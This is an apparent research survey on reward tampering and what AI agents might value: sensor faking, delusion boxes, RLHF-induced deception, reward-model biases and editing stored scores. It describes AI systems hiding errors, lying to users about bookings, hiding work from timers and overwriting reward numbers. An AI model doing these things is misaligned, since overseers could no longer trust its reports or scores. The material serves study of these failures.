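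By the upstream rule, an agent that maximises reward may have an incentive to tamper with the sensor reading. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a version of their grid world in which the agent sees only four tiles, above it and to its right. The reward function receives the same view and gives reward according to the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. If the agent steps on a certain tile, a fake diamond appears in its view and moves with it, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent can cover all four visible tiles with fakes, but if it tries to add a fifth, they all disappear.

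The grid contains one real diamond, which the agent can push into the goal area by moving one step up and one step right. If each diamond in view is worth 1, this earns 1 per time step from then on. The agent can also collect four fakes, walk to where its view covers the goal area, and earn up to 4 per time step. A real diamond would then add nothing, because the fakes already fill the view. An agent that tampers with the reward function instead may still have to move real objects, but here the agent only has to stand in the right place.

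The length of the episode determines which strategy earns more reward. Suppose the faking takes 12 steps and neither strategy earns anything until it is complete. In an episode of m steps, the honest agent earns m − 2 and the tampering agent earns 4(m − 12). At 15 steps the honest agent earns more, 13 to 12, but at 16 steps the tampering agent does, 16 to 14. A reward-on-the-episode seeker could therefore work honestly in short episodes and tamper in long ones without any change in what it values.

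The agent in this example maximises reward, but the reward function never changes and only counts diamonds in the view. An agent that valued a view showing as many diamonds as possible in the goal area would behave the same way.

### Shared and separate sensors

The fakes also block the agent's own view, since it shares its observations with the reward function. This is a problem if the agent still needs to see where it is going. In the diagram, arrows run from the reading to the agent's next action and from there to later rewards, so the agent has some reason to keep the reading accurate. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could cover that camera and keep its own view clear. Everitt and colleagues conclude that separate sensors strengthen the overall incentive to tamper.

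The same applies to a coding agent that reads the timer log to decide which of its edits to keep. If it first makes the clock run slow by an unpredictable amount, it can no longer tell which edits help. It could avoid this problem by tampering only after its last edit, or by running a private timer. If the evaluator uses a separate log that the agent never reads, the agent loses no information by falsifying that log. Sharing a sensor therefore protects the sensor only while the agent's plan depends on the program's real speed, and an agent that can simply type "0.0 seconds" may have no such plan.

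### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, ask what different kinds of agent would do if they could rewrite everything they observe. Their idealised agents consider every computable environment that fits their experience and choose the action with the highest expected value, which no real computer could do. Each agent observes the world through a "delusion box", a program that can alter observations before the agent receives them. The agent writes this program as part of its action. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged.

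A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can make the box output the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to the box being real, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes that the agent would get a perfect reward if there were no box. The agent will certainly use the box once

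P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If the model expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work, it needs to be about 67% sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure. Exploration can make it as sure as it needs to be.

Of the four agents Ring and Orseau consider, the goal-seeking agent is the closest to a model that values sensor readings. It succeeds once its observations match a fixed description, and it prefers to succeed early, so it uses the box if faking the right observations takes fewer steps than producing them in the world. The prediction-seeking agent, which tries to predict its next observation correctly, uses the box to feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict.

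The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, whose goal is to rule out as many theories of its environment as possible. A sequence that it wrote itself can't help it rule out theories about the world beyond the box, so Ring and Orseau expect it not to use the box consistently. They present these results as arguments, not full proofs.

The reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and leave the rest of its observation alone, so it can still observe the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer do so. This is again the drawback of using the same sensor to observe the world and to measure what the agent values. A language model that values what the evaluator sees could often avoid this problem, because the evaluator's log is separate from the model's own input.

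In another version, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Under simplified conditions, the reinforcement-learning agent then has the same best strategy as an agent that aims only to preserve its original code. This is because once the box supplies maximum reward, the agent can lose reward only if something changes the code that controls the box. A coding agent that valued only the current episode's log would have a similar but weaker incentive to protect its false entry until the episode ended.

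### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard (2012) argues in *Model-based Utility Functions* that agents can avoid the delusion box if they assign value to the state of the world as they understand it. His example is his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges their happiness from that belief, not from what he can currently see. Because he cares about the dogs, he has a reason to avoid delusions that would stop him from knowing how they are.

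Hibbard's agent first finds the model of the environment that best explains its history h of actions and observations:

λ(h) = argmax_q P(h | q) ρ(q)

Here q is a possible model, ρ(q) is the probability the agent gave it before gathering evidence, and P(h | q) is the probability of the history if q is correct. The agent then calculates utility from the hidden states z of its chosen model q₀, weighting each by its probability:

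u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) u_{q₀}(h, z)

Suppose the coding agent assigns utility 1 to a program that runs in under 5 seconds and 0 to any other. Before seeing the log, it thinks there is a 5% chance that its program is that fast. The timer correctly reports whether a program is under 5 seconds 99% of the time, and the log now reads 1.0 seconds. If the agent has left the log alone, Bayes's rule raises the probability to 0.0495/(0.0495 + 0.0095), or about 84%, so the expected utility is 0.84. If the agent wrote "1.0 seconds" itself, it would see the same entry whether the program was fast or slow, so the probability stays at 5% and the expected utility at 0.05. The agent can distinguish these cases only because its history includes its actions as well as its observations.

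In the barometer example, Hibbard's agent values the pressure and treats the readings as evidence of it. His proposal needs a way to identify the pressure in a model that the agent has not learned yet. He suggests that designers supply specifications, such as text descriptions or images, for the agent to match against structures in its model. The match may fail, and he says the approach won't work in arbitrary environments. He supports it with worked examples but does not prove that a broad class of agents would avoid deluding themselves.

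The ambiguity that Cohen and colleagues described could also return at this stage. If the specification for "a fast program" consists of examples of logs with short times, the agent could match the specification to the log. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) acknowledges that his method requires an accurate model of the world. He argues that agents with inaccurate models would fail in much simpler ways, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

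### When rewards based on beliefs work

Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's idea by giving the reward function access to the agent's belief state, the internal summary of past actions and observations that the agent uses to predict what it will see next. In a neural network, this could be a long list of numbers. The reward function has to interpret these numbers, which creates a new problem if retraining changes what they mean. One predictor might represent 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained predictor might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the first predictor would then reward the opposite behaviour.

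An agent that plans with future changes to its predictor in mind may want to preserve the current one, so that its later actions still serve its current goal. An agent that plans as though it will always use its current predictor has no incentive to influence later ones. Both results assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictor affects the world only through the agent's actions.

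Even the second kind of agent behaves as intended only under further conditions. The reward function must interpret the belief state correctly, or the agent may find beliefs that the function mistakenly counts as success. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it has completed the task. If the predictor learns only by predicting future observations, its training does not push it to track facts that no future observation could reveal.

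The fake-diamond example meets these conditions. The agent starts with a clear view and can clear it again by trying to add a fifth fake. A system therefore predicts future views better if it remembers where the real diamond is, even while fakes cover the lens. In the coding example, a later run with an accurate timer would likewise make it useful for the predictor to represent the program's real speed. If the predictor never had to predict anything after the false log, it could learn to predict false logs well without representing that speed.

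Everitt and colleagues also prove that a reward function with access to the whole history of actions and observations can prevent input tampering if some fixed policy reliably performs the task. The function can reward the agent for following that policy exactly. This has little practical use, because designers who knew the policy could program it directly.

### Detecting tampered measurements

Researchers have tried to find out whether a trained network's internal state contains the information that belief-based rewards would need. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues took language models trained to predict several measurements of an outcome and tried to extract from them whether the outcome had really happened.

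In one of Roger and colleagues' four datasets, each example is a short Python program that starts with a diamond in a vault and adds, removes or replaces objects. Three measurements check the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed description. Some programs remove the diamond but leave a hard rock behind and change the vault's code, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond. The researchers call such a case a fake positive.

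The training data included a trusted set, in which the measurements always matched the truth, and a larger untrusted set, in which they sometimes didn't. The detection methods had no access to the true answers for the untrusted set. The main score was the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Dataset | Outcome to detect | Training examples | Fake positives | Result |
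|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still there | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | 10% of the untrusted set | Four methods beat simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets its profit target | 3,825 | 13% of all examples | Three methods beat the baselines |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | 5,313 | 2% of all examples | Two methods beat the baselines |
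| Function correctness | A program is correct | 113,560 | 5% of the untrusted set | No method beat the baselines |

On the stories, the best method trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to recognise examples in which some measurements were positive and others negative. Such disagreement may be a sign of failed tampering, and Roger and colleagues hoped that the probe would also recognise successful tampering. The method still performed much worse than a probe trained on the true answers. The paper is inconsistent about how close the four successful methods came to this upper bound on the diamond dataset.

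The researchers built the discrepancies into the data rather than training a model to tamper, so the experiment gives no evidence about what tampering models value. They also did not test the detectors against a model trained to evade them. In the text and function datasets, failed tampering left no strong evidence, which may partly explain the weaker results.

Whether disagreement between sensors reveals tampering could depend on which component the agent values. Suppose two timers record the same run. An agent that values one log would falsify that log and leave the other alone, so the two would disagree. An agent that values the rating, and knows that the reward model compares the logs, would falsify both. Checking for disagreement might therefore catch the first agent but miss the second.

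Related work continues under the name mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to flag cases where a model produces its output in an unusual way. EleutherAI, a research group, found that detectors in its original task could reach perfect accuracy just by checking whether the prompt contained the name "Alice" or "Bob". It replaced these with varied sets of names and used different Alice-like names in the test data and the trusted data. This made the problem harder on some datasets, so a high score on the original task could have overstated how well a detector would work against subtler triggers.

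### Interference with timers

Training on program speed has produced cases close to the running example. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes training a model with reinforcement learning to make code for graphics processors run faster. The benchmark's timer recorded the start and end of work on the processor's main queue. During the initial training, the model wrote code that moved calculations to other queues, which the timer did not wait for, so the recorded time was shorter than the real one. The researchers then made the timer wait for every queue.

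*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports similar behaviour by agents on a later benchmark for the same kind of code. Some agents hid work from the timer. Others returned a stored result instead of repeating the calculation, because the benchmark timed the same calculation repeatedly. Other exploits manipulated the testing environment. The benchmark now checks for hidden work and for tested code that replaces the functions that measure time.

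Hiding work on another queue leaves the timer's code intact but changes how recorded time relates to real running time in a way the designers didn't intend. It therefore counts as input tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definition. Replacing the timing functions would be a clearer case. Returning a stored result is closer to specification gaming, like storing the answers in advance in the coding example.

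Many shortcuts in this kind of training fake the work without falsifying the measurement of its speed. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) identifies six types of hack in a task that required the model to write custom code for the processor. In one, the model called the existing routine that it was supposed to replace. In others, it wrote custom code that did nothing useful or that the program never ran.

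The timer cases show that reinforcement learning can produce input tampering, but they don't show what the model valued. A model that valued the log, the verdict or the stored number could have written the same code, and so could one that had only learned that a certain way of arranging calculations tends to work. If the score came to depend only on whether the program's output was correct, a model that valued the log would still hide work from the timer, while a model that valued the score would have no reason to. It might still do so for a while out of habit.

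## Models that value the verdict of a human or a reward model

An agent that values a short time in the timer log can stop once the log shows one, regardless of how anyone judges it. If it values the evaluator's verdict instead, it has to predict how the evaluator will respond to the log and the accompanying report. Its behaviour then depends on who or what the evaluator is and which of the evaluator's responses it cares about.

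### Four kinds of verdict

Suppose the agent's new program runs in 10 seconds but gives wrong answers when the input file is empty, and the agent knows this. An engineer reviews some of the agent's work, a reward model scores some, and a test program checks the rest. The table lists four things that "a good verdict" could mean to the agent.

| What the agent values | What it might do about the fault | What would be no use to it |
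|---|---|---|
| The engineer sincerely approves of the work | Leave the fault out of a well-written report | Pressing her for a rating she doesn't believe in |
| The engineer enters a high rating | Flatter her, or warn that a low rating will delay her project | Improving her opinion when she would give a high rating anyway |
| The reward model outputs a high score | Add text that raises the score, even if a person would find it odd | Impressing the engineer |
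| The test program passes the work | Nothing, unless a test uses an empty file | Writing a persuasive report |

Any of these agents might simply fix the fault if that were easy and the evaluator were likely to notice it. The engineer's opinion and her rating also usually agree, and differ only when something such as fear or haste makes her enter a number she doesn't believe.

An agent could change a person's standards, even though she has no grading instructions for it to rewrite. For example, it might persuade the engineer that empty files don't matter, and she would then sincerely approve of a program that fails on them.

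Ordinary training can distinguish some of these goals. Asking a person to judge every attempt would cost too much, so developers use reward models, which score some attempts that nobody reads. An agent that wants the engineer's approval of such an attempt has no reason to do well on it. Training on these attempts therefore favours a goal about the reward model's score, or about what a person would think if she read the work, over a goal about any actual person's opinion.

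### Returns computed from belief

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the original model to score well with the reward model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the people see only part of what the original model did.

Let s be the course of events, O(s) the record that reaches the evaluator, and G(s) the true return, meaning how much the events are really worth to her. After seeing the record, she gives probability B(s′ | O(s)) to each course of events s′ that might have produced it. The return she assigns is

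G_obs(s) = Σ_{s′} B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

The real events affect the value of this formula only through the record they leave. Lang and colleagues assume that the more one record's G_obs exceeds another's, the more likely the evaluator is to prefer it. With enough comparisons, standard RLHF therefore learns G_obs, up to a constant, and trains the model to raise G_obs instead of G.

In the main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then a package called CUDA. Installing the driver adds 1 point, installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed CUDA installation subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that suppresses error messages, but to the evaluator a hidden failure is 1 point worse than a visible one. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure and that it never tried to install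 CUDA.

| What happens after the driver is installed | What the log shows about CUDA | True return | Return the evaluator assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | Success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails openly | An error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides it | Nothing | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stops without trying | Nothing | 1 | −2 |

The −2 is the average of 1 and −5. An agent that leaves error messages on gets 11 half the time and −4 the other half, which averages 3.5, and the evaluator also assigns it 3.5. An agent that suppresses them has a true average of 3.0, but the evaluator assigns it 4.5, the average of 11 and −2. Training on the evaluator's judgements therefore favours hiding errors.

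Hiding errors no longer benefits the agent once the evaluator, seeing a silent log, gives a hidden failure a probability above five-sixths. But this much suspicion can also lead training to favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose CUDA installs only one time in ten and she gives a hidden failure a probability of 0.9. The agent should stop after installing the driver, for a true return of 1, but she would value the resulting silent log at −4.4. She values an attempt to install CUDA with errors visible at −2.5, which is also its true average return, so training favours an attempt that will probably fail.

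Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways this kind of training can go wrong, provided that the same events always leave the same record. A policy, or rule for choosing actions, that is best by G_obs but not by G must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a policy that is best by G but not by G_obs. Deceptive inflation means that the evaluator overestimates the first policy by more on average than the second, and values it more highly. Overjustification means that she underestimates the first policy by less than the second, but it achieves less.

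The example also shows how an agent's behavior depends on which component it values. An agent that values an error-free log would suppress errors however suspicious the evaluator was. An agent that values the evaluator's verdict, and knows how suspicious she is, would stop suppressing errors if her suspicion rose above five-sixths.

An evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaves, and reasoned perfectly, would get the average right even from an empty log. Real evaluators don't know this, so Lang and colleagues ask whether developers could correct for the evaluator's beliefs. In four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed, the correction found the best policy in three and failed in the one shown in the table above. In that case, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so developers can infer only an average value for the two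 kinds of success from the evaluator's choices. Those choices are compatible with a return function that gives an enormous reward for succeeding with errors suppressed.

A long task can unfold in too many ways for any evaluator to assign a probability to each. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead model the evaluator as having beliefs about a few features of the work. The true return is λ·R and the evaluator's judgement is ε·R, where λ lists how strongly each feature is present, ε lists how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and R lists the value of each feature.

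In one of their examples, the evaluator misses a security vulnerability in a piece of code. If she never recognises vulnerabilities, the entry of ε for vulnerabilities is always 0, and her feedback is compatible with any value for them, including a positive one. The ambiguity disappears if she also judges a piece of code in which she does notice a vulnerability. Suppose she gives 1 to code that she thinks is merely valid, and −4 to valid code in which she notices a vulnerability. Her value for a vulnerability must then be −5. Developers who know that she missed a vulnerability in the first piece of code can correct that code's value from 1 to −4.

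The correction requires the developers to know what the person believed, and Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to estimate this. It also comes after she has given her rating, so an agent that values the rating itself would still gain by hiding the vulnerability, while one that values the corrected score would gain nothing.

### People who misjudge what they can see

An evaluator can see a whole program and still not have time to understand it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another of the same size to write programs. They recruited 35 people to judge the answers, allowing three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge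 the programs, allowing ten minutes per program. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
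| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. On the programs, the evaluators spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the training than before, so they had not become lazier. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that flaws in the reward caused the effect.

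Before training, the model often gave inconsistent arguments for its wrong answers, sometimes defending one choice and then choosing the other. After training, it argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. Its incorrect programs could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote, whereas the earlier model's incorrect programs typically failed the first.

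The programming result shows that a model can mislead people without revealing which part of the reward process it values. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests available. They chose this rule because it imitated how the students checked code, and its verdicts correlated with a student's almost as well as two students' verdicts did with each other (0.59 against 0.63). The trained model wrote code that misled people, even though its reward came from tests. It may have been trying to satisfy human readers or to pass simple tests, or it may have learned coding habits without having any goal about evaluation.

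### Users and language-model judges

A model usually doesn't know who its paid evaluators are, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most of them share. Users reveal more about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models.

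In one task, the user asked for a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users talked about urges such as taking drugs. Some rewarded the model for encouraging these urges, and it learned to do so. When only 2% of users gave such feedback, the model learned to identify those users from their background information and encourage their urges, while still giving the others appropriate advice.

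In the booking task, the user sincerely approves because the agent has deceived her into believing that she has a ticket. An agent that values her approval and one that values her thumbs-up could both tell this lie.

Williams and colleagues also asked a model trained on the therapy-like task to write out its reasoning, which it had not done during training. The model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even when the user's description made that hard to believe. Taken literally, this reasoning would mean that the model valued the user's welfare and not her feedback. Williams and colleagues suspect that training on the answers had distorted the reasoning into a justification for whatever earned reward, and they warn that written reasoning may not reflect what produces the behaviour. A model's failure to mention ratings in its reasoning is therefore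 poor evidence that it doesn't value them.

One obvious safeguard is a language-model judge, a model instructed to assess another model's output. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried training the model against the rejected conversations instead of discarding them. These filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

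In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. The filter removed the conversations in which the judge recognised harm, and user feedback then selected the most pleasing of the rest, so training favoured manipulation that the judge didn't recognise. The model could have learned this without knowing that there was a judge. In the therapy-like task, the judge recognised most of the harm, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that passed.

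A model that valued the judge's verdict for its own sake could also look for wording that the judge generally mistakes for harmless, and use it in tasks where training had never rewarded it. The experiment doesn't test for this, because the feedback rewarded every reported harmful strategy.

### The quirks of a reward model

A reward model's score can be thought of as a person's judgement plus an error:

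r_j(x) = h(x) + e_j(x)

Suppose a typical person would score a plain report at 0.8, and two reward models both give it that score. The same person would score a report padded with meaningless text at 0.5. The second reward model agrees, but the first gives the padded report 0.9. An agent that values the first model's score will therefore pad its report, while an agent that values the second model's score will write the plain one. The more outputs an agent can choose from, the more likely it is to find one that its reward model greatly overrates, so two reward models that agree on ordinary work can still lead to very different behaviour.

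Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found that ten open reward models ranked answers to the same question very differently, although all ten had ranked highly on a standard benchmark for reward models. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which meant about 128,000 answers for some models and 256,000 for others. Even models from the same developer ranked the answers very differently.

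Some of the reward models' preferences are hard to connect with any human judgement. For example, one model scored "LOVE" at 4.56 and "Love" at 4.28. The reward models also overrated common tokens, and some gave low scores to words for certain groups of people, possibly as a side effect of training them to penalise harmful text. An agent that valued such a score could raise it by leaving those groups out of answers that should mention them.

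Longer answers can exploit a reward model's errors too. They are closer to normal use than one-word answers, and small differences between one-word answers might not matter in a full report. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model repeatedly propose and refine guesses about which features a reward model wrongly rewards. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often gave higher scores to responses with redundant spacing or invented content. In the coding example, this might lead an agent to add extra blank lines to its report and describe tests it never ran.

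Their method also shows that a language model can find such errors without anyone telling it where to look. An agent that could query its own reward model during an episode could search in a similar way. Without that access, it would have to rely on behavior that training had reinforced or on what it had read about reward models.

### A model trained to exploit reward-model biases

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit systematic biases it had read about in reward models, and to conceal that it was doing so. This made it a model organism, meaning a model with a deliberately trained trait, in this case a hidden goal of pleasing reward models. They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it.

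Anthropic later repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and released the result as an *open source replication of the auditing game model organism* (2025). The model was first trained on synthetic documents that described 52 reward-model biases. As in pretraining, these documents were ordinary text rather than conversations with users. Later stages taught the model to exploit biases and to hide its goal.

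The model's behaviour outside its training is more informative than its behaviour on biases it has practised exploiting, because training could have produced a separate habit for each of those. Such a habit would give it no reason to act on a bias it knew only from the documents, whereas a goal of pleasing reward models would. Anthropic reports that the replica's behaviour in tests outside the training distribution shows it had internalised the goal. This supports the idea that a language model can combine such a goal with facts it has read about its evaluator, without having to observe its score.

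The goal is also broader than getting a high score from one particular reward model. The documents described what reward models favour, and the model tried to provide it in conversations where there may have been no reward model. The goal is therefore somewhere between valuing an actual score and valuing the score a typical reward model would give.

Three of the four teams found the hidden goal, according to *AuditBench* (2026), a later collection of models for testing such investigations. Questioning the model may not be enough to find the goal, since automated attempts to expose it through conversation alone failed on Anthropic's replica.

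Comparing the model with its earlier self offers another approach. In *Diff Mining* (2026), Kocher, West and colleagues gave the same ordinary web text to a model before and after fine-tuning and calculated

Δ^v(x) = ℓ_FT^v(x) − ℓ_B^v(x)

for every token v at each point x in the text. The two terms are the raw scores, called logits, that the fine-tuned model and its base version give to v as the next token. Tokens whose scores rise often may hint at what the model learned, even if it never writes them. On models with injected biases, this turned up tokens related to about a third of the biases without the researchers having to search for any in particular. That would give an investigator a start, but a list of biases doesn't show whether one goal lies behind them or many separate habits.

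Marks and colleagues gave the model its goal on purpose, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary training would produce one. The methods that found this goal also may not work as well on goals that arise unintentionally. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had earlier distinguished the good and bad outputs of a deliberately corrupted model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on the misleading programs from their own RLHF training.

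### Would valuing sincere approval be safer?

Sincere human approval is arguably the most benign verdict for a model to value. An agent that wants the engineer to think well of its work gains nothing from a high recorded score alone, and it can't achieve its goal with strange text that appeals only to a reward model. People also disapprove of lying, theft and sabotage in situations that no training task covers, so wanting their approval might still guide the agent there.

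Human behaviour offers some support for this. People often behave well when nobody is watching, and *Reward Function Design*, an essay on how to reward AI systems without making them ruthless, attributes this partly to a drive for approval. According to the essay, people find it rewarding just to imagine how friends and people they admire would react, and this is part of what we call pride. An agent with a similar drive might mention the empty-file fault in a report that nobody was going to read, because it would imagine how disappointed the engineer would be to find out.

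But this kind of pride depends on whose reaction a person imagines. In one of the essay's examples, someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels proud when mocking a stranger in skinny ones. A model trained to please a chosen authority could adopt that authority's prejudices along with its standards.

The more basic objection is that the engineer's approval can be sincere but mistaken. If the agent values what she actually thinks, hiding the fault works as well as fixing it and is often easier. She would withdraw her approval if she discovered the deception, so the agent has a reason to keep her from finding out, at least until the episode ends. The agent would have a reason to tell her about the fault only if it valued what she would think if she knew everything.

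Ordinary training may not produce that concern. *Reward Function Design* argues that a reward based only on visible behaviour can't distinguish punishing a lie from punishing getting caught in one, and predicts that an AI will learn to avoid getting caught. Its explanation of human pride relies on the brain rewarding a person for a thought, which almost no current training method does. The argument mainly concerns a hypothetical AI that learns as the brain does, and the essay extends it to language models only if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning instead of pretraining.

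The benign outcome is still possible under that condition. Pretraining text describes many people who feel ashamed of praise they didn't earn, so a model could begin reinforcement learning with a preference for deserved approval. But if the engineer would give 0.5 to a report that admits the fault and 0.8 to one that omits it, every such episode gives more reward to an agent that wants her approval than to one that wants to deserve it.

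## Models that value the stored number

Changing a score from 0.5 to 1.0 in the score table satisfies an agent that values the stored number, but not one that values the reward model's rating, because the rating is still 0.5. But training software usually stores a score in several places, and an agent could value any of these copies.

### Copies of the score

Suppose a script writes the coding agent's score into the table that the trainer reads. A logging program copies the score to a chart for the developers, a leaderboard displays the scores of the best attempts, and a backup saves the table overnight. An agent could come to value one of these copies instead of the score in the trainer's table, because they all match unless someone tampers with them.

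These goals would lead to different behaviour if a model found the bug that Redwood Research imagines, which lets a model overwrite the reward used for the update. A model that values that reward would use the bug even if its code failed the tests and the logged reward stayed low. The developers' chart might show 0.1 while the trainer used 1.0, so developers would see the model keep repeating behaviour that appeared to score badly. A model that values the charted score would ignore the bug and edit the log.

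The trainer may also process a score before using it. *HaPRL* (2026) describes training a model to answer questions about images by inspecting parts of them. Another model judges its work on five dimensions, such as whether it looked at the right evidence. Software limits each score to between 0 and 1 and recalculates the weighted total, so a malformed answer from the judge can't set the reward directly.

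For a general search task, the evidence score has a weight of 0.30. If the judge gives 0.5 on every dimension, the total is 0.5. Changing the evidence score to 5 would raise the total only to 0.65, because the software caps the score at 1. Changing any total the judge wrote would have no effect, because the software recalculates it. An agent that valued the number in the judge's answer could be satisfied with either change, but an agent that valued the trainer's number would have to tamper after the recalculation or falsify several of the separate scores.

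Many trainers then subtract the average score of several attempts at the same task. In the earlier example, the four attempts scored 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, so the best attempt's push was +0.3. If the model had changed that attempt's score to 1.0, the average would have risen to 0.625 and the push to +0.375. If it had instead set the other three scores to 0, the push would have risen to +0.675.

A model that values its score relative to other models' scores has a reason to lower theirs, unlike a model that values only its own score. Redwood Research lists this relative score as a possible goal and suggests that models with this goal might be less likely to collude with one another.

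### Editing the number or the code behind it

A coding agent normally finishes its work before anyone scores it. If it writes 1.0 in the table early, the script will probably overwrite the entry. The agent could leave a small program running that waits for the score and changes it, or it could alter the script to write 1.0 regardless of the rating.

The two methods affect training differently. Suppose one of four attempts alters the script before any of them has a score. All four then receive 1.0, which is also the average, so training reinforces none of them, including the one that tampered. If the agent changes only its own entry, its score is above average and training reinforces the tampering. Training of this kind therefore favours the narrow edit, even though both methods give the agent the number it wanted.

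An altered script also affects the scores of later attempts, possibly by other models. A reward-on-the-episode seeker gains nothing from those scores, so it would alter the script only if that were an easier or safer way to raise its own score.

An agent may be able to reach the code without ordinary access to files. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A capable agent could use it to set the score directly, even though the designers had given it only the game's controls. In another of their examples, a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward.

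### Rocks and diamonds in numbers

Everitt and colleagues write the reward that an agent receives at time t as

R_t = R(S_t; Θ^R_t)

The reward at time t, R_t, depends on the state of the world, S_t, and the settings of the reward function, Θ^R_t. The intended reward uses the designers' settings, Θ^R_*, in place of Θ^R_t. An agent can raise R_t by changing the world or the settings, but changing the settings does not raise the intended reward.

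In their grid of rocks and diamonds, the formula becomes

R_t = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in the goal area)

Suppose the settings start at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. The agent can switch a setting by stepping on that setting's tile, and stepping on the user's tile corrects both settings. Everitt and colleagues count visiting the setting tiles or walking around the user to avoid the correction as tampering.

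The table below assumes one diamond, two rocks and enough room in the goal area for all three. It gives the reward at each time step once the agent has finished moving things.

| Agent | What it does | Reward received | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it receives | Sets both values to +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Judges by its current function and plans for later changes | Avoids the user and the setting tiles, and collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
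| Judges by its current function and ignores later changes | Lets the user correct the function, and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The second and third agents use current-function optimisation. At time k, each evaluates the future by adding up R(S_t; Θ^R_k), so it scores every later state with the reward function in place when it chooses. Neither benefits directly from changing a later function to give higher rewards.

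The second agent protects its current function because it takes its later self's behaviour into account. The third plans as though its current function will guide all its later actions, so it expects to lose nothing by passing the user and doesn't go out of its way to avoid the correction. Once corrected, it may have to remove rocks it had put in the goal area.

Everitt and colleagues claim that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function, meaning that tampering would be a way to get more reward. The agent has no such goal if the function already gives the maximum reward in every state, because no change could increase it.

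According to the second claim, an agent that plans for later changes has no reason to influence its reward function except to preserve it. This requires three assumptions:

- The function affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- The function reveals nothing about how the world will change.
- The function judges the state of the world, not its own settings.

If others could read the function, for example, an agent might change it to convince them that it intended to cooperate. It might also change the function if the user's reaction would reveal something useful. The third claim is that an agent that ignores later changes to the function has no instrumental goal to influence it. This claim depends only on the first and last assumptions.

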